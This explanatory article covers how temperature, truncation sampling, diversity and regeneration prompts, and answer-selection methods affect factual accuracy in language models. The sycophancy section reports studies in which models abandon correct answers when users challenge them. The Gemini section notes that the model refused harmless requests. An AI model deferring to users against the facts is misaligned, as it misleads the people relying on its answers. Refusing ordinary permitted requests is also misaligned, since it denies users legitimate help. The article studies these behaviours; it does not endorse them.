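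*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested thirteen open-weight models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 on questions that called for longer answers, with the model reasoning its way to a result. The questions were school mathematics problems from GSM8K and harder multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. On MMLU-Pro, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points of accuracy when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, and the other seven lost at most 10.

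Most of the lost right answers became responses that ran into the length limit or never stated an answer. The share of such responses rose by 26 to 78 percentage points in the six fragile models, while the share that stated a wrong answer did not rise. La Rosa had another model label a sample of the failures. In that sample, every Llama 3.1 8B response that hit the limit at temperature 1.3 had degenerated into incoherent text, while those that hit it at 0.7 were coherent but too long.

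Higher temperatures seem to do more harm when responses are longer, as expected from the arithmetic. Responses on MMLU-Pro were about twice as long as on GSM8K, where only two models had large drops in accuracy. When La Rosa raised the temperature to 2.0 for three models, each model's accuracy collapsed earlier on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K. The two tests differ in other ways, so length may not explain the whole gap. Each test had only 50 questions, and all 50 from MMLU-Pro were about business, though the main contrast also appeared on a second, broader set.

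Users can easily tell that a long solution is useless when it turns into nonsense, but a short factual answer can go wrong in one or two tokens and still look normal, as "Sydney" does.

### What truncation can and cannot remove

Truncation sampling is good at preventing a collapse into nonsense. At a temperature of 1.3, every truncation method La Rosa tried improved the fragile models' accuracy. The best method for each model and test brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at a temperature of 0.7. In the example with a hundred wrong tokens, min-p at a common setting would remove all of them.

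On six models whose accuracy held steady at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, truncation had little lost accuracy to recover, and no truncation method clearly beat plain temperature sampling. The largest observed gain was 3.3 points, though the data are consistent with a true gain of up to 9.

Truncation can also protect a short answer if the model is confident. On the capital question, min-p at 0.1 sets the cutoff at a tenth of Canberra's 0.80, or 0.08. All four wrong cities fall below it, so only Canberra remains. But the result depends on whether the program truncates before or after it applies the temperature. If it first applies a temperature of 2, Canberra falls to 0.50 and the cutoff to 0.05, while each wrong city rises to 0.125 and stays in the running.

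The award question is harder because Hadoop has a higher probability than Mach, so any shortlist that contains Mach also contains Hadoop. Top-k with k set to 2 leaves only these two and raises Mach's probability from 0.30 to 0.43 at T = 1. But no combination of temperature and shortlist can raise Mach's probability above one half, and a shortlist of one token guarantees a wrong answer.

Suppose the request is "Name one Spanish-speaking country" and the model gives Mexico 0.40, Spain 0.30, and Peru, Chile and Cuba 0.10 each, the same five probabilities as on the award question. Top-k, top-p and min-p will treat the two requests identically because they use only the probabilities. Keeping all five candidates gives useful variety on the country request, where every candidate is correct, but it allows four wrong answers on the award question. Probability can be spread out because many continuations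 are good or because the model is unsure which one is right, and truncation rules don't distinguish between these cases.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, trace this problem to the model's probabilities and identify two requirements that models fail to meet. They call one order calibration, which means that every valid next token ranks above every invalid one. The other is shape calibration, which means that each token's probability is in proportion to the number of valid responses that begin with it. (Neither is calibration in the more common sense of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.)

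To test whether models rank valid tokens above invalid ones, researchers had models begin a response, tried different candidates as the next token, let the model finish each version by greedy decoding, and asked a judge model to grade the results. After the opening "In" in one story, the 208th candidate led to "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", which fell short of their standard. The 507th led to "Inebriated by the scent of rain on hot asphalt", which got full marks. Even a candidate ranked about 35,000th, which led to "In Darth Vader's castle", resulted in a story with full marks. Any shortlist long enough to include the good openings would also include many bad ones. The judge agreed with human annotators about 81 percent of the time, so some labels will be wrong, but valid and invalid tokens were clearly mixed together.

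They also tested tasks where they knew every valid answer, such as naming a random US state. As the temperature rose, much of the probability went to responses that were not states before the states became equally likely. They then tried a cutoff that used the number of valid next tokens at each step, but not which tokens were valid. With Llama 3.1 8B, this cutoff worked perfectly on the states. The model had ranked the valid tokens first, and ordinary truncation rules failed because they kept too many or too few tokens.

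Truncation rules don't account for how many right answers a question has. If a cutoff did, it would keep only one token at each step on a single-answer question, leaving aside differences in wording, which is the same as greedy decoding. For "Name a US state", it would keep every token that can begin a state's name.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also show that the trade-off compounds over a response. Their proof assumes that valid tokens always rank first, which favours the model, and that probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next. If temperature is the only control and nearly every response must be valid, the effective share of valid responses that a model can produce falls by at least about half with each position where several tokens would be valid. After ten such positions, it is at most about one in a thousand. Real probabilities are less regular, but the result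 suggests why developers who want variety keep raising the temperature, and why most of the variety they gain consists of errors.

### Why an early study found little effect

In 2024, when advice about temperature was mostly anecdotal, Renze and Guven ran one of the first systematic tests. They gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, a multiple-choice exam of 100 questions drawn from ten problem sets. Each model answered every question ten times at each temperature from 0.0 to 1.0. None of the nine showed a statistically significant change in accuracy, and neither did GPT-3.5 on an exam of 1,000 questions.

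Fastowski and colleagues present their results as contradicting Renze and Guven's earlier finding. They say that finding covered temperatures up to 1.6, but it covered only those up to 1.0. When Renze and Guven tested GPT-3.5 at higher temperatures, accuracy dropped quickly and reached zero at about 1.6, by which point the text was incoherent. Both studies found that accuracy falls above 1.0.

Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of questions. Renze and Guven averaged over questions that a model gets right under greedy decoding and questions that it gets wrong, so gains could offset losses. This appears to have happened on two of the ten problem sets, one on analytical reasoning and one on mathematics, where accuracy on individual problems differed significantly between temperature zero and higher settings while the average stayed about the same. Fastowski and colleagues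 kept only questions that the model initially answered correctly, so there were no gains to offset the losses.

Renze and Guven found no statistically significant change, but that also doesn't rule out a small one. Most of the nine models' scores fell slightly as the temperature rose. Their test treats the scores at each temperature as if they came from separate sets of questions, so it is poor at detecting a small but consistent decline on the same questions.

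Newer tests mostly support the finding that average accuracy changes little between 0 and 1:

- In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tested 1,094 questions about rarely mentioned facts, the rate of complete answers from four recent open-weight models differed by less than half a percentage point between temperatures 0 and 1.
- *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared four temperatures up to 1.0 on questions about supplied documents. Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and for any one model the best and worst temperatures rarely differed by more than 3 points.
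- *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) is an exception. Of six models tested on engineering problems, two from Google's Gemma 4 family barely reacted to temperature. The others declined between 0 and 1 when they answered without a reasoning phase, and the worst fell from 54 to 42 percent.

Below a temperature of 1.0, the effect depends on the model and the task, and is usually small on average. Above 1.0 it can be very large, and the temperature at which accuracy drops sharply differs from model to model. Differences in post-training are one reason. Llama 3.1 8B and Hermes 3 8B share a base model, but in La Rosa's test, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered Llama's MMLU-Pro score by 38 points and Hermes's by 19.

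Most of these experiments switched off the reasoning that many current models do before they answer, so it is unclear how far the results apply when models reason first. La Rosa tested one model with reasoning on and saw a 10-point drop, but on only 25 questions.

Renze and Guven recommended temperature zero for problem-solving because it makes results easier to reproduce without lowering accuracy. That is still reasonable advice for someone who wants the same answer each time, but their results give no reason to expect more correct answers at temperature zero.

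### Why a low temperature cannot supply a missing fact

On the award question, lowering the temperature from 1 towards zero raises the probability of Hadoop from 0.40 towards 1.00. The probability of Mach rises slightly at first, then falls towards zero. Changing the temperature raises all the probabilities to the same power and rescales them, which never changes their order, so no temperature can make a right answer the most likely one if it starts out second.

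If the model has no information at all, temperature makes no difference. Suppose it gives each of 365 possible birthdays the same probability. Raising equal numbers to any power and rescaling them leaves them equal, so each date keeps a chance of 1 in 365 at every temperature above zero. A real model would give some dates slightly higher probabilities, perhaps because they appear more often in its training text. A low temperature would then make it answer consistently with one of those dates.

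A model will always lack some facts, because many are arbitrary, like birthdays. Mohsin and colleagues calculate that the number of training examples a model needs to learn yes-or-no facts with random, independent answers grows at least in proportion to the number of facts. They also argue that a model of limited size has to compress what it learns, and that the resulting errors affect arbitrary details most, such as dates and the attributes of obscure people or things.

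## How asking for different answers produces invented ones

Unlike a higher temperature, a diversity prompt can change which answer a model ranks first, because the model computes its probabilities from all the text it is given, including the instruction. The most probable reply to "What is the capital of Australia?" is Canberra, but the most probable reply to "Give me a different capital of Australia" may well be Sydney.

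Greedy decoding doesn't prevent this. If the instruction has made a wrong answer the most probable one, greedy decoding returns it every time, and truncation sampling keeps it as the most probable candidate. A developer who sets the temperature to zero for accuracy can still get invented answers because one line in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's messages) asks for variety.

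### List prompts

Jain and colleagues use a list prompt, adapted from earlier work, to request a given number of responses "that represent diverse values". This wording makes sense for a question about politics, but a date of birth doesn't represent any values, so the model has to guess what should differ. Requesting five responses also suggests that five good ones exist.

The model writes the list from top to bottom, and each item depends on the ones above it. Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, express this as a product. For a prompt c and responses y₁ to yₙ,

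P(y₁, …, yₙ | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The model in the earlier example gives Canberra a probability of 0.80 and Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Perth 0.05 each, so it will probably list Canberra first. If it then follows the request for different answers literally, it can't repeat Canberra, and the probability of each other city rises to 0.25 for the second item. By the fifth item the list contains all five cities, and four of them are wrong no matter how high a probability the model originally gave Canberra.

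Zhang and colleagues theorize that an assistant whose training has made its answers more alike responds to a request for one item with the most typical item, and to a request for a list with an even spread of related items. When they asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet to list US states, every state did come up equally often. This is ideal for states. For the 2014 ACM award, however, the related items are well-known pieces of software, and an even spread would make Mach, the real winner, no more prominent than Hadoop or Eclipse.

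Asking for a list produces some wrong answers even when many right ones exist. Zhang and colleagues put together 40 questions with at least 20 right answers each and had models list 20 at a time. The lists covered 64 percent of the known answers, compared with 10 percent when the models gave one answer per request, but the share of correct answers fell from almost 100 percent to 96 percent. For a question like "Name a US state", the wider coverage is worth the small loss of accuracy. But the loss also suggests that models sometimes keep adding to a list after running short of right answers, which happens after the first item when a question has only one.

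Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that later items in a list also tend to be worse on open-ended requests. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, they had 18 open-weight models list as many valid answers as they could, and scored the answers with a model trained to predict human ratings. With a model picked at random for each request, answers averaged 4.9 out of 10 when requested one at a time and 3.7 when requested as a list.

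### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose a variant of the list prompt called verbalized sampling, which asks the model for, say, five possible responses sampled at random from the full distribution, each with a numerical probability. They argue that a model asked for a distribution will produce one close to what its base model learned. For US states, the stated probabilities roughly matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web pages. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the mismatch, measured by KL divergence (zero for a perfect match), was 0.12, compared with 0.44 for a plain list and 16 for separate requests.

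A sensible reply to the question about Australia's capital might give Canberra a probability of 0.96 and four other cities 0.01 each. The format still requires four wrong answers, but the probabilities mark them as unlikely. If the developer's program shows the user the most probable candidate, the answer is right, but if it picks one of the five at random to get variety, the answer is wrong four times in five.

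The stated probabilities also don't measure whether a response is true. The prompts Zhang and colleagues tried define the number as, for example, how likely or how typical a response is. A popular misconception is a typical response, so a model could follow the instruction correctly and still give the misconception the highest number.

Another version of the prompt is worse suited to factual questions. It asks for responses from the "tails" of the distribution, each with a probability below 0.10, to get more unusual stories and jokes. When a model reliably gets a factual question right, the correct answer has a high probability, so following this instruction would exclude it and leave only wrong answers.

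Zhang and colleagues tested factual accuracy on 300 SimpleQA questions. The table shows average percentages across nine models. The top answer is the one with the highest stated probability, or the first answer if no probabilities are stated.

| Prompt | Top answer right | At least one of five right |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 31.0 | 43.0 |
| List | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| Verbalized sampling | 32.9 | 44.8 |
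| Step-by-step reasoning, one answer | 34.2 | 47.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with verbalized sampling | 34.8 | 48.5 |

They conclude that verbalized sampling does not reduce factual accuracy. This seems right for the top answer, though most of the gain in the last row comes from the reasoning. But neither column counts the wrong answers among the other four candidates, which users can see when a program displays the whole list or picks from it at random.

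With verbalized sampling, a right answer appeared among the five candidates for 44.8 percent of questions. If the five candidates were always different, only about 9 percent of them would be right, and a program that picked one at random would do far worse than one that asked the question directly. The real share is probably higher, since Jain and colleagues found that models often repeat an answer within a list. The stated probabilities are also an unreliable guide to the right candidate, which was not the top answer in more than a quarter of the cases where it was present.

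The averages for the plain list hide differences between models. Compared with the direct question, accuracy on the first item fell from 44 to 37 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 42 to 31 percent for Qwen3-235B, but rose from 18 to 23 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of this is noise, but Qwen's drop looks too large for that. It is also a little surprising, because the first item has no earlier answer to differ from. Asking for a list may itself have changed what the model treated as a good answer.

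In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for plausible but incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, to use as training data. When they asked directly for one such solution, the model gave a wrong answer only 34 percent of the time. With verbalized sampling and step-by-step reasoning, it did so 89 percent of the time. This suggests that a model asked for a single solution tends to give the right answer even when told to avoid it, and that asking for several solutions with probabilities weakens this tendency, which developers who want facts would rather keep.

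Later researchers have questioned whether asking for probabilities improves on asking for a plain list. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches on questions with a fixed set of valid answers, such as naming a country in North America. After 50 answers, GPT-4o had covered 90 percent of the valid ones with their plain list prompt, 84 percent when that prompt also asked for probabilities, and 69 percent with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding probabilities to the list prompt made almost no difference.

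In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o target distributions, such as 70 percent A and 30 percent B. When they asked for one draw at a time, the model nearly always gave the same letter. When they asked for a list of examples or a set of probabilities in one reply, its answers came within 0.03 of the target on average, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. So the improvement came from asking for everything at once. However, the prompt gave the distribution, which no one can do for a fact that the model doesn't know.

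Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026) are more critical in *DIVERGE*. They report that prompting methods of this kind added little diversity and substantially reduced quality on open-ended questions that users might put to a search system. They were promoting a rival method, which is a reason for some caution. All three comparisons weaken the case for choosing verbalized sampling over a simple list, but they used tasks that allow more than one response, so they don't show which format invents fewer answers when only one is correct.

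### What "a different answer" takes for granted

A regeneration prompt gives the model its own reply followed by a line such as "Can you generate a different answer?", a wording that Jain and colleagues quote from earlier work. The model might treat this line as a request for variety or as a sign that the user thinks the first answer was wrong. Either interpretation makes it less likely to repeat that answer.

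In linguistics, a presupposition is something that a sentence takes for granted. "When did Darwin win the Nobel Prize?" presupposes that he won one, though he died before the prizes existed. "Give a different answer" presupposes that another acceptable answer exists. There are many acceptable jokes about coffee, but if the first answer gave a person's birthday correctly, every different answer is wrong.

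Asking for a different answer reduces accuracy most on subjects where the model is usually right. If the first answer is right with probability p, a second answer that must differ from it can be right with probability at most 1 − p. A model that is right 95 percent of the time on its first try would be right at most 5 percent of the time on its second.

Suppose that the model draws its first answer at random, then excludes it, rescales the other probabilities and draws again. On the capital question, the first answer is Canberra 80 percent of the time, and the second answer is then always wrong. In the other 20 percent of cases, the first answer is a wrong city, and the second is Canberra 84 percent of the time. Accuracy therefore falls from 80 percent on the first answer to about 17 percent on the second.

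On the award question, the model gives Hadoop a probability of 0.40, Mach 0.30 and three other pieces of software 0.10 each. The same calculation leaves accuracy at exactly 30 percent, because the chance of moving from a wrong answer to Mach, the correct one, equals the chance of moving away from Mach. With greedy decoding, the second answer is always wrong on the capital question and always correct on the award question.

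Real models don't follow this instruction literally. If they did, at most one of five answers to a single-answer question could be right, or 20 percent, yet GPT-4o scored 30 percent on SimpleQA under the regeneration prompt. It must often have reworded its answer or declined to change it. This protects the user from some invented answers, and small changes in the prompt's wording may affect how often it happens. A model can meet a request for "a different response" by rephrasing, but a request for "a different answer" leaves less room for that.

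### Abandoning a correct answer

Studies of sycophancy, the tendency of models to defer to users even when this makes their answers less accurate, come close to testing the presupposition. The researchers let a model answer, challenge it and record whether it changes its answer. A challenge is more hostile than a request for variety, since it usually implies that the answer was wrong, but it is also less demanding, because the model can keep its answer without disobeying.

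Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged the answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B gave to trivia questions, using four scripted lines such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the first answer was right, the models replaced it with a wrong one 42 and 43 percent of the time, and Llama also withdrew it without offering another in 8 percent of cases. When the first answer was wrong, the models switched to the right one only 13 and 14 percent of the time, though there were just 34 such questions per model.

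Before the challenges, Qwen answered about 47 percent of the original pool of questions correctly, and Llama 56 percent. If the rates above held for the whole pool, a single challenge would lower both models' accuracy to about 33 percent. Aamir and Bin Adil used greedy decoding throughout, so random sampling did not cause these changes.

These are very small models, and larger ones are often steadier. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice exam questions. After a model answered correctly, they showed it a short argument for a wrong option, with no user objecting to its answer. The rate at which models abandoned correct answers ranged from 17.5 percent for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4 percent. The temperature was again zero, and reasoning modes were off.

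All seven models gave way to the argument more often when the prompt presented it as their own work from an earlier session. The average increase was 7 percentage points, and for Qwen3.5-4B it was nearly 19. This may matter for repeated regeneration when the model's earlier replies remain in the context. If the second reply contains a wrong answer and a fluent justification, both appear as the model's own work when it generates the third. Nikeghbal and colleagues did not test that situation directly.

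Some models change their answers for good reasons. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 trials on eleven commercial models and compared each challenge with a control in which the model was only asked to answer again. Some of the trials used arithmetic questions, which let them check whether a changed answer was an improvement. After a mildly worded challenge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 65 percentage points. It usually did so by redoing the calculation. Under most of the polite challenges, between 70 and 91 percent of its replies contained new working, compared with 15 percent in the control. The great majority of the replies with working ended on the right answer.

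By contrast, when a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. It changed its answer in 98 percent of its replies to challenges that showed no working.

Sonnet's method requires something to recalculate. A model can't recalculate a birthday or an award winner, so a request to look again may only hint that its first answer was unwelcome. Uncertainty seems to make this worse. On a separate set of moral questions, Huang and Zhang found that a mild challenge moved models' answers by about 37 points more when their repeated answers had been split than when they had been unanimous. Those questions have no agreed right answer, so the figure measures change rather than error.

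None of the three studies tested a plain request for a different answer, and their results don't support a confident guess about its effect. In Aamir and Bin Adil's tests, "Are you sure?" affected Qwen the most, while an upset user affected Llama the most. On Huang and Zhang's moral questions, a model's response to an opposing opinion was almost no help in predicting its response to a challenge that offered no alternative. A model that keeps its answer under one wording may change it under another, so a developer would have to test the exact prompt in use.

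### Asking for several solutions to one problem

Troshin and colleagues tested both listing and repeated requests on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. They used five versions of the open-weight model Qwen3 and compared three ways of getting several solutions:

- They asked for one solution five separate times, so that no attempt could see another.
- They asked for "multiple different solutions" in a single reply and let the model decide how many to give.
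- They asked for one solution at a time and showed the model all its earlier ones. This prompt said that the final answer could stay the same, provided the solution was new.

The sampling settings were the same throughout, with a temperature of 0.6. The table shows average accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the average number of distinct final answers per problem.

| Model | Separate requests | List | One at a time, earlier ones shown |
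|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91 (1.13) | 90 (1.04) | 87 (1.07) |
| Qwen3-8B | 91 (1.06) | 90 (1.03) | 91 (1.03) |
| Qwen3-14B | 94 (1.05) | 92 (1.05) | 73 (1.25) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 92 (1.10) | 90 (1.04) | 89 (1.08) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 89 (1.24) | 73 (1.19) | 87 (1.16) |

In most cases accuracy fell by three points or less, and the models hardly ever offered incompatible answers. The solutions varied in method, which is what a student who asks for another way to solve a problem would want. Troshin and colleagues reduced each solution to its arithmetic steps and measured the share of unique steps in each set of solutions. It was 31 to 48 percent with separate requests, 56 to 65 percent in lists, and 56 to 80 percent when the model could see its earlier solutions.

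Two results look much worse. Qwen3-14B lost 21 points when it wrote solutions one at a time, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost 16 when it wrote a list. Something other than the pressure to differ must have gone wrong. Qwen3-14B wrote its first solution before there was anything to differ from, so about 94 percent of its sets should have contained at least one correct solution, but only 83 percent did. Troshin and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the program that extracted the answers.

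The counts of distinct answers should also be compared with caution. The lists contained only 2.3 to 3.9 usable solutions on average, compared with more than four for separate requests, so there were fewer chances for different answers to appear.

A new method can still introduce new errors. Troshin and colleagues illustrate their measures with a problem in which 240 boxes, 40 percent of the total, are empty, and the task is to find how many are full. Two solutions use decimals and correctly reach 360. A third uses fractions and correctly finds 600 boxes in all, but then miscalculates three-fifths of 600 as 280.

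These results are much more reassuring than one would expect given that at most one of several different answers can be correct. This is probably because the models could solve most of the problems, and because "different solutions" in mathematics naturally means different ways to reach the same answer. Neither reason applies to a question about an obscure date. The prompt that explicitly allowed the same final answer also removed the false presupposition that there were several correct answers.

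### Gemini's pictures of people

The best-known failure of this general kind came from Google's Gemini chatbot, which gained the ability to create pictures of people in February 2024. Users soon found that requests for German soldiers in 1943 could produce pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms, and requests for American senators of the 1800s could produce pictures of Black and Native American women. Later that month, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

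Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people. Google did this because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those set in a particular historical context. Raghavan wrote that the model had also, separately, become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

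A request for a picture of a soldier has no single correct answer, but history limits what an accurate picture can show. Google had applied the same preference for variety to requests that left a person's appearance open and to requests that largely settled it. Google had also built this preference into the product, whereas with a diversity prompt the user asks for variety.

Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature came back. In August 2024, Google announced that Gemini would again create images of people, using a newer image model called Imagen 3. The feature would at first be available only to paying subscribers and in English, and Google ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals and any depiction of minors. Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, but did not explain what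 would now determine when the people in a picture should vary.

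## When varied attempts help on questions with one answer

Variation can help even on tasks with one correct answer. On hard problems, several different attempts often beat one careful attempt, which is why many strong systems for mathematics and programming sample numerous solutions. But whether the extra attempts help depends on what happens to them afterwards.

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) had an open-weight model with one billion parameters answer each of 512 school mathematics problems from GSM8K 32 times, then compared several ways of choosing one answer from the 32.

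| How the final answer was chosen | Right answers (percent) |
|---|---|
| One attempt at random | 20.9 |
| Most common answer | 45.5 |
| Perfect checker | 77.2 |
| Checker with 10 percent of verdicts reversed | 53.1 |
| Checker with 30 percent of verdicts reversed | 28.7 |
| Checker that looks only at the answer's format | 21.3 |

The attempts were the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the method of selection.

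### Attempts with a checker

Researchers measure the value of repeated attempts with pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 5 percent, the probability that all 20 attempts fail is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so pass@20 is about 64 percent. This gain requires the attempts to vary. On the ACM award question, greedy decoding would return Hadoop all 20 times. At a temperature of 1, Mach has a probability of 0.30, so five sampled answers include it at least once 83 percent of the time.

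Something still has to pick out the right answer from the attempts. Tests can do this for a computer program, and proof-checking software can do it for a formal proof. Obscure facts, such as a person's birthday, seldom have an equivalent, because anyone with a reliable record of birthdays could look up the date without the model's guesses.

A high pass@K can also come from guessing. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right one 94 percent of the time. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as the difference between pass@K and the accuracy after selection. In Hou's experiment, the gap for majority voting was about 32 points.

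When right answers are rare, even a fairly accurate checker can accept more wrong answers than right ones. If a model is right 5 percent of the time, 32 attempts contain on average 1.6 right answers and 30.4 wrong ones. A checker that errs on 10 percent of each accepts about 1.4 right answers and 3.0 wrong ones, so a random pick from the accepted answers is right only about a third of the time. More attempts don't improve this share, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. With a perfect checker, 32 attempts would produce a right answer 81 percent of the time.

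### Best-of-N selection

In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses, a scorer (often another trained model) gives each a score, and the program returns the highest-scoring response. That response is correct only if the scorer gives at least one correct response a higher score than every wrong one.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that more attempts can first improve the result and then worsen it. Suppose that scores follow bell curves, and that right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more widely spread scores. With few attempts, the averages matter most. With many attempts, a wrong answer is likely to receive an extremely high score and win. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

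n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

attempts, where μ is the average score, σ is the spread, and c and w stand for correct and wrong answers. If right answers average one point higher and have a spread of 1, while wrong answers have a spread of 1.5, this happens at about 7 attempts. If the spread of the wrong answers is 1.25, it happens at about 3,000. If the two spreads are equal, it never happens.

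The formula gives a rough scale, not the best number of attempts. But it suggests that a developer should test a scorer at the number of attempts the product will use, since a scorer that works well on 4 responses may fail on 400. Confabulated answers could be a particular problem if the scorer gives higher scores to specific, fluent text, since some would rank very highly.

### Changing the prompt between attempts

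Developers can also get varied attempts by changing the prompt each time. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversified Sampling Improves Scaling LLM inference*, added a randomly chosen sentence to each prompt. The sentence gave the model a role such as "mentor", advised it on how to approach the task, or came from Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". In other versions, a model first suggested a way to solve the problem or reworded the question. None of these changes involves asking for a different answer, so they don't imply that a second correct one exists.

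GPT-3.5 Turbo made ten attempts at each programming problem in a test called HumanEval. Adding sentences to the prompt raised the share of problems with at least one correct solution from 20.5 percent to between 30.5 and 31.5 percent, and a nonsense poem helped about as much as sensible advice. The starting figure is low for that model, so the added sentences may partly have compensated for a poor original prompt. Suggesting approaches increased the number of solved problems by 13 to 16 percent on three tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming. In some versions, GPT-4o-mini supplied the suggestions, which may account for part of the gain.

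Much of the benefit also seems to depend on the temperature. On APPS, a set of competition programming problems, the best of the added sentences raised the number of problems solved by about 54 percent at a fixed temperature of 0.6. When Wang and colleagues compared plain sampling with prompts that included an added role, each at its own best temperature, the role raised the number solved by only 16 percent.

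They counted a problem as solved if any of the ten attempts was right, so achieving their results in practice would require a selector that always picks a right attempt when there is one. Hou's results suggest that a real selector could lose much of the gain.

### Mixing temperatures

Different questions have different best temperatures, so spreading the attempts over several temperatures seems sensible. Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible mix, as measured by pass@K. For at least some numbers of attempts, this mix beat any one fixed temperature by about 10 percent. The advantage was much smaller when they chose the best single temperature for each number of attempts.

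Mixing temperatures wastes attempts. Suppose a model solves one question 10 percent of the time at a low temperature and another 10 percent of the time at a high temperature, and almost never solves either at the other's temperature. If each question gets 20 attempts, split equally between the two temperatures, only ten are useful, which gives a 65 percent chance of solving it. If the model solves each question 6 percent of the time at an intermediate temperature, using that temperature for all 20 attempts gives a 71 percent chance. Splitting is better only if the success rate there is less than about half of the peak rate. Orly and colleagues found that the useful temperatures for questions of similar difficulty usually overlap enough for one temperature to work well.

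The number of attempts also determines which questions the temperature can affect. With 20 attempts, a model will almost certainly solve a question it gets right half the time, and will almost never solve one it gets right once in ten thousand attempts. Temperature matters most for questions with success rates of about 1 in 20. Because these are similarly difficult, one temperature can suit most of them.

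Developers who can't run such tests can spread their attempts evenly over a range of temperatures. In Orly and colleagues' experiments, this did only slightly worse than a single well-tuned temperature.

### Majority voting

Without a checker or scorer, a program can return the most common final answer from several attempts, a method called self-consistency. Variation helps here only if the wrong answers differ from one another.

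Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over six alternatives, at 10 percent each, the most common of five answers is right 60 percent of the time, with ties broken at random. If all its wrong answers are the same, the most common answer is right only 32 percent of the time. With 25 answers, it is right more than 90 percent of the time in the first case and 15 percent in the second.

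A vote over many samples returns the answer the model gives most often. For a one-token answer, that is also the greedy answer, so the vote would return Hadoop on the award question.

Many solutions to a mathematics problem can lead to the same answer. For example, a model might give ten correct solutions a probability of 4 percent each and one flawed solution a probability of 10 percent, while its other solutions all reach different wrong answers. Greedy decoding may well follow the flawed solution because it is the most probable, but in a vote among sampled solutions the correct answer would get about 40 percent.

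Voting has worked well on school mathematics. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) notes that self-consistency raised accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 percentage points in the 2023 study that introduced it, and voting raised the accuracy of Hou's small model by about 25 points.

Voting helps much less on hard multiple-choice questions, where wrong answers have few options to scatter over. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had two small models attempt each of 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test 64 times. Compared with a single attempt, a vote lowered the chance of a right answer on 57 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 66 percent for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34 to 37 percent for Qwen and from 27 to 31 percent for Llama, because voting raised that chance a great deal on some questions. Strong agreement was not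 a reliable sign of a right answer either. On the questions where each model's attempts agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5 percent of the time for Qwen and 28.6 percent for Llama.

Different models can still make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

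Reasoning before answering can also make a model's wrong answers agree more. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the rate rose from 38 to 51 percent. But reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were right, from 37 to 14 percent. These effects roughly cancelled out. On the mathematics problems, voting over eight attempts removed about a quarter of the errors whether reasoning was on or off.

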